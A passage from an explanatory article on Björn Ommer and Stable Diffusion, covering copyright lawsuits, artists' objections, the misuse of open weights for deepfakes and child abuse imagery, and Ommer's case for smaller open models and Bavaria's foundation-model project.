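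Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the first complaint in October 2023, but in August 2024 he allowed copyright claims in a revised version to go ahead against all four companies. The artists had cited a statement by Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. The extraction tests do not support his claim that the file could recreate any image. Orrick decided only that the allegations were plausible enough to pursue, not whether the companies had infringed copyright or whether fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying, protected them.

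In a separate California case, the car photography company Evox Productions accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION instead, after finding one of his pictures in its dataset. LAION publishes links to images, but it had downloaded his picture to check it against its caption. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 because German law allows copying for text and data mining in scientific research. The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected his appeal in December 2025 and allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Both rulings concern the copy LAION made while compiling the dataset, so they do not settle whether a company may train a commercial model on the images, or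 whether that model is a copy.

The plaintiffs in these suits have sued the companies that trained, distributed or sold the models and, in Kneschke's case, the organisation that compiled the data. None has named LMU or Ommer as a defendant, even though CompVis hosts the first weights on its Hugging Face page.

### Consent, pay and style

Many artists object to how the model was made, regardless of how many exact copies it produces. They object that companies took their published work without asking or paying and used it to build a product that competes with them. A user of Stable Diffusion can type an illustrator's name and within seconds get pictures similar to a recognisable style that the illustrator may have needed years to develop. A client who is happy with one of these pictures no longer needs to commission the artist. The model can imitate the style because it was trained on the artist's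 pictures and on captions that named the artist. Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name became a popular addition to prompts, is among those who joined the Californian suit.

Copyright offers limited help because it protects particular works but generally not styles. Somepalli and colleagues left style out of their definition of copying partly for this reason. When they named about 20 classical and contemporary artists in prompts, the model often reproduced known paintings with varying accuracy. It copied a painting's style even when it copied less of the content.

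Licensing could address part of the objection, but a deal with an image library does not guarantee artists a fair share. Getty itself announced a licensing deal with OpenAI in June 2026. Gould (2026) writes in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that the deal raises questions about the fair treatment of artists.

In his interview with Runway, Esser said that such models generalise in practice and "can actually produce more diverse content than what they're trained on", although people might suspect that the model draws on specific training images or can produce only those. The tests support this for most pictures, but not for the memorised ones. His answer also does not address the artists' complaint. Living illustrators object that the model can apply their style to any new subject, which is itself a case of generalising very well.

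Ommer told LMU that he wanted to make the computer a more powerful tool for human creativity, not turn it "into an automatic artist and make artists unemployed". He cited the artist Joseph Beuys, for whom human beings were the real artists because only they are self-determining, and said he wanted a machine that follows his instructions without being self-determining. That is a reasonable view of authorship when someone uses the tool with care, but it does not settle whether anyone owes money to the people whose pictures trained the model. A publisher can also use the same tool either to help an illustrator or to avoid hiring one.

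## Ommer's case for open and smaller models, and the record of misuse

Ommer has defended the public release of Stable Diffusion in interviews since 2023. He argues that open models keep a few companies from controlling the technology, and that models small enough for ordinary computers let people use AI without handing over their data. Open weights have also let people adapt the model to make sexual images of real women and of children.

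### Reasons for releasing the weights

Ommer's first argument concerned control of research. In re:publica's *#rp23 keynote speaker Björn Ommer* (2023), an April interview before a conference in Berlin, he said that image models had needed so much computing power that only a few large companies seemed able to use and develop them. Some companies cited the risk of misuse as a reason for secrecy. Ommer told LMU in July that this reasoning, taken further, would leave the research to "a small handful of tech companies". He added that open-source software had shown how much quality improves when many people can study the code and build on it.

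By November 2023 Ommer was putting more weight on data protection and independence. He argued in LMU's *We are not taking part in the scaling race with our algorithms* (2023) that anyone who relies on a large company's servers to analyse patient data hands over sensitive information and becomes dependent on that company's computers. With an open model, somebody has to do the expensive initial training only once, and others can then fine-tune the model on their own data without sharing that data with a company overseas. Ommer likened reliance on foreign computing to Germany's earlier reliance on a single outside energy supplier, and he wanted the country to expand its own data centres quickly. He made the same case for local models in an interview, LMU's *AI* (2025), saying they would strengthen "our sovereignty".

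The research on memorisation supports his point about letting many people study a model. Somepalli and colleagues could test Stable Diffusion for copied images because they had its weights and could search part of its training data. But in his reply to the secretive companies, he discusses who gets to do the research without addressing how much harm an open release might cause, or whether a narrower one, such as the researchers-only access of August 2022, would have been enough.

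### Whether 2022 was a safe time

Ommer also thought 2022 was a suitable time to open up the research and make the public aware of the possible consequences. He told re:publica that this was because the technology was not yet good enough for people to commonly take its images as real.

His own group's 2021 paper gives a reason to doubt this. Rombach, Ommer and their colleagues wrote that cheaper image generation would make it easier to create and spread manipulated pictures, and that deepfakes, or deliberately manipulated images, were a common problem that disproportionately affected women. A fake sexual picture can humiliate the woman it shows even when viewers know it is fake, so less realistic images offer only limited protection.

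The timing argument also rests on what the model could do on the day of its release. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them, and the results soon improved. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, and Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, reported in *Generative ML and CSAM* that open-source developers had made sexual images of adults increasingly realistic. They said pictures indistinguishable from photographs would probably be common very soon. People were already using the same models to make child sexual abuse images. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff call the open diffusion models of 2021 and 2022 a "significant step-change" because they enabled misuse by people with and without technical skills.

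Timing is therefore a better argument for demonstrating the model publicly than for releasing its weights. CompVis had already put a web demo of the research model online in April 2022, which let people try it without having the weights. But a demo does not let other researchers examine or adapt the model. Ommer also expected development to continue around the world whatever his group did, and he called for a broad public discussion of how people should and should not use generative AI.

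### Why nobody can recall the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, but Stable Diffusion is a file that people can download and run offline. If a website deletes the file, downloaded copies still work, and their owners can upload them elsewhere.

Fine-tuned versions are even harder to control because many are small add-on files that change how the original model behaves. People can share these files privately and use them offline, which makes detection "exceptionally difficult", according to *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The IWF is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed.

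The licence's ban on harmful uses is hard to enforce, because the licensor cannot see what people generate at home and would have to identify a user and go to court. The output filter is optional. These measures can guide a company that wants to follow the rules, but they do little to stop someone determined to make abusive images.

Websites that host models have more influence. Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory urged legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those that lacked safeguards and were often used to make abusive images. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. However, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that around the end of that year the version still had more than 3 million downloads a month on the site, because other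 copies were available there.

### Abuse images in the training data

Before making this appeal, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images, for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reported the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The search used hashing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). A program calculates a short code from each image and compares it with the codes of known abuse images, so researchers do not have to look at the pictures.

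The study found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. That is a tiny share of the dataset's five billion images, but the true number is probably higher because Thiel checked only a subset of the files and hash matching misses any image that nobody has catalogued.

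LAION took LAION-5B offline, along with LAION-400M, which CompVis had used to train its research model. In 2024 it released a cleaned version of LAION-5B with thousands of links removed, as described in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). The cleaned version helps anyone training a new model on the data, but it doesn't change the Stable Diffusion weights that people already have.

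In a 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, Thorn called version 1.5 a "uniquely high risk", partly because its training data included known abuse images. Thorn also pointed to the data's mixture of explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children, which would have remained even if the abuse images had been removed.

Thiel could do this study because LAION had published its links. Outsiders cannot check a company's private dataset in the same way, so the finding does not show that LAION's data were worse than the data used to train closed models.

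### Deepfakes and abuse images since the release

The same case study provides the most direct evidence about Stable Diffusion and child abuse images. In November 2024, Thorn found that models based on version 1.5 and further trained on explicit images of adults were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark-web communities devoted to them. Some offenders had also fine-tuned models on real abuse images. Version 1.5 came from Runway, not CompVis, but it continued the same model.

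For deepfakes of adults, Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute provide the most detailed count. They collected every model on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", and found 34,439 with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The count covers fine-tuned versions of any image model, so it does not measure the misuse of Stable Diffusion alone.

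In a second count, the researchers separated Stable Diffusion from FLUX, Black Forest Labs' model family. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for versions with either name in the title, left out those with few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand.

| | Stable Diffusion | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| Versions examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Made for deepfakes of identifiable people | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
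| Share of those deepfake models that depict women | 95% | 97% |
| Downloads of the deepfake models on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

FLUX had been available for only about five months, but its deepfake versions had almost as many downloads on Civitai as Stable Diffusion's. FLUX comes from former CompVis researchers, not from the group itself. By late 2024, much of the new deepfake activity had moved to FLUX, a stronger model with downloadable weights.

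The researchers judged each model by its name and description and generated no pictures with them. A download could lead to thousands of images or none. The researchers could not examine models that people shared privately, or establish how many deepfakes were sexual. Many uploaders hinted at this use, but explicit labels were rare, perhaps because both sites restrict such material.

Hosting rules also seem to affect how many deepfake models a site carries. About 18% of the examined models on Civitai were for deepfakes, compared with 4% on Hugging Face, which explicitly forbids content published without the consent of the people it shows. The two sites attract different users and the researchers set different download thresholds for them, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. The researchers found no models on either site designed for photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai reported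 blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material. Moderation can therefore make harmful models harder to find, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

The IWF's figures cover AI image and video generators in general. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which implies that still images fell from roughly 7,000 to about 4,500. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026 alone, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

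The IWF's totals count only the images its analysts found. They are good evidence that the problem is growing, but they do not identify the models used, so they cannot show how much of it comes from Stable Diffusion. Much of the recent video material must come from other systems, because the 2022 model makes only still images.

People misuse closed systems too. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using its chatbot Grok to create and share undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. Grok's image generator ran on the company's servers, so keeping the weights private had not prevented the abuse. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* also reports that in 2025 the organisation found websites that offered explicit chats with simulated child characters and could generate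 criminal images. Such sites may run open models, so they are weaker evidence than Grok.

The Grok case shows that a closed model can be unsafe when its operator allows too much. But the operator can still block a type of request for everyone, and a regulator knows which company to hold responsible. Neither is possible once thousands of people have their own copy of a model. According to Pandey, Britain now targets some of these people directly by making it illegal to adapt an AI model to create child abuse images or to distribute such a model.

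### Efficiency and scale

Ommer argues for smaller models partly to widen access and partly because of how he expects AI to progress. In November 2023 he told LMU that adding computing power and training data was no longer enough to make models "more intelligent". He still saw a role for large models. A model has to be trained on a great deal of data before it can handle the whole visual world, he said, but developers can then adapt it to a specific use and make it smaller.

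Two years later he told LMU that events were confirming this. Development had become so expensive that even large companies could not keep making models bigger, and they needed genuinely new data. He wanted systems to learn from fewer, better-chosen examples. He expected people to use compact applications derived from large models, much as they use apps on top of an operating system. Dictating an email on a phone, for example, does not require a model with many billions of parameters.

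By May 2026 his position was more modest. In *Artificial intelligence is like electricity*, he acknowledged to Lüber (2026) that large language models benefit from more and more data, and that Germany might not be well placed to compete for power and chips. But he didn't think Germany had to compete there, because its strength lay in industry, where a system for a production line needs specific data and expert knowledge more than millions of pictures from social networks. The next day, MCML's *Björn Ommer Featured in Bavaria’s AI Initiative on Tagesschau* (2026) reported his view that progress would depend on more efficient approaches, which could also open AI to start-ups and smaller organisations.

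The largest companies are still scaling. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were on course to spend $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Their models and those of other leading developers have kept improving. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a score above the earlier trend.

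Ommer was therefore wrong to suggest in 2025 that cost would soon stop the growth. The capability gains are harder to interpret because the companies have improved their methods while adding hardware, and an overall score cannot separate the two effects. His narrower claim, that smaller models are good enough for many specific tasks, does not depend on growth slowing.

His group's recent work offers some support for that claim. *Adapting Self-Supervised Representations as a Latent Space for Efficient Generation* (2025) introduces RepTok, which takes the compression in latent diffusion much further. Stable Diffusion shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 8, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32, or 1,024 positions. RepTok represents the whole image with a single vector. It starts with an encoder already trained to describe images without human labels. The researchers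 fine-tune only the vector that summarises the image, so that it also holds enough information to rebuild the image. A penalty keeps the vector from moving too far from its original direction. A second network then generates the image from this vector.

An attention layer makes about a million comparisons for a grid of 1,024 positions. A single vector leaves nothing to compare, so the network that generates it can do without attention. The total saving in computation is smaller than this suggests, because the decoder is also a generative model and has to supply the detail. The researchers report competitive results for images generated from class labels "at a fraction of the computational cost", and also extended the method to text prompts.

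RepTok provides good evidence that image generation can be efficient, but it relies on a pretrained encoder. This fits Ommer's idea of training a general model once and adapting it with little compute. It offers little evidence on whether small models could match the largest ones on broader tasks such as programming or mathematics.

Another recent method, patch forcing, removes noise from different parts of an image at different rates. In *Denoising, Fast and Slow* (2026), the network predicts how difficult each patch is, and noise is removed faster from easier patches so that they provide context for harder ones. This improved image quality over strong baselines, and the researchers see it as a way to direct computing power to the parts of an image that need it most. CompVis also lists public code for transferring motion between videos, separating style from content and reconstructing 3D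 scenes. A paper co-written by Ommer won the best paper award at GCPR, a German conference on pattern recognition, in 2026.

### Ommer's public roles and the Bavarian model

By November 2025 Ommer was LMU's Chief AI Officer and co-chair of the Bavarian AI Council, roles that put him in a position to influence policy as well as research. His group had by then joined ELLIOT, an EU-funded project to develop open models that work with many kinds of data, according to LMU's *Launch of EU project ELLIOT for new AI foundation models* (2025).

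At the DLD conference in Munich in January 2025, Ommer spoke about keeping Germany a centre of innovation. According to DLD, he said Germany needed to build up expertise in developing AI, and he praised the Bavarian government for building a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt.

The state announced the launch of that project on 23 April 2026. Ommer coordinates the research with Wolfram Burgard, a robotics researcher at the University of Technology Nuremberg. According to UTN (2026), the project emphasizes open source and a model that combines several types of data, with health and robotics as the first applications. FAU (2026) reports that the project brings together 48 researchers from eleven universities and that Bavaria is providing €54.5 million for computing and 28 posts for early-career scientists.

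The project is at an early stage. Researchers will be able to use its Nvidia GPUs, in Erlangen, from 2027, according to MCML's *Development of a New AI Foundation Model* (2026), and LMU advertised a research post on the project starting in October 2026. The computing budget is less than one ten-thousandth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026, although their figure covers much more than training AI models. Bavaria will therefore depend on the efficiency Ommer advocates.

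If the project releases its weights, nobody will be able to recall them, as with Stable Diffusion. MCML reported that in September 2026, during a debate about superintelligent AI, Ommer told the broadcaster n-tv that human misuse was the most tangible risk today. For a model that works with medical data and controls robots, the developers will need to test for misuse before the release, while they can still change the model for everyone.
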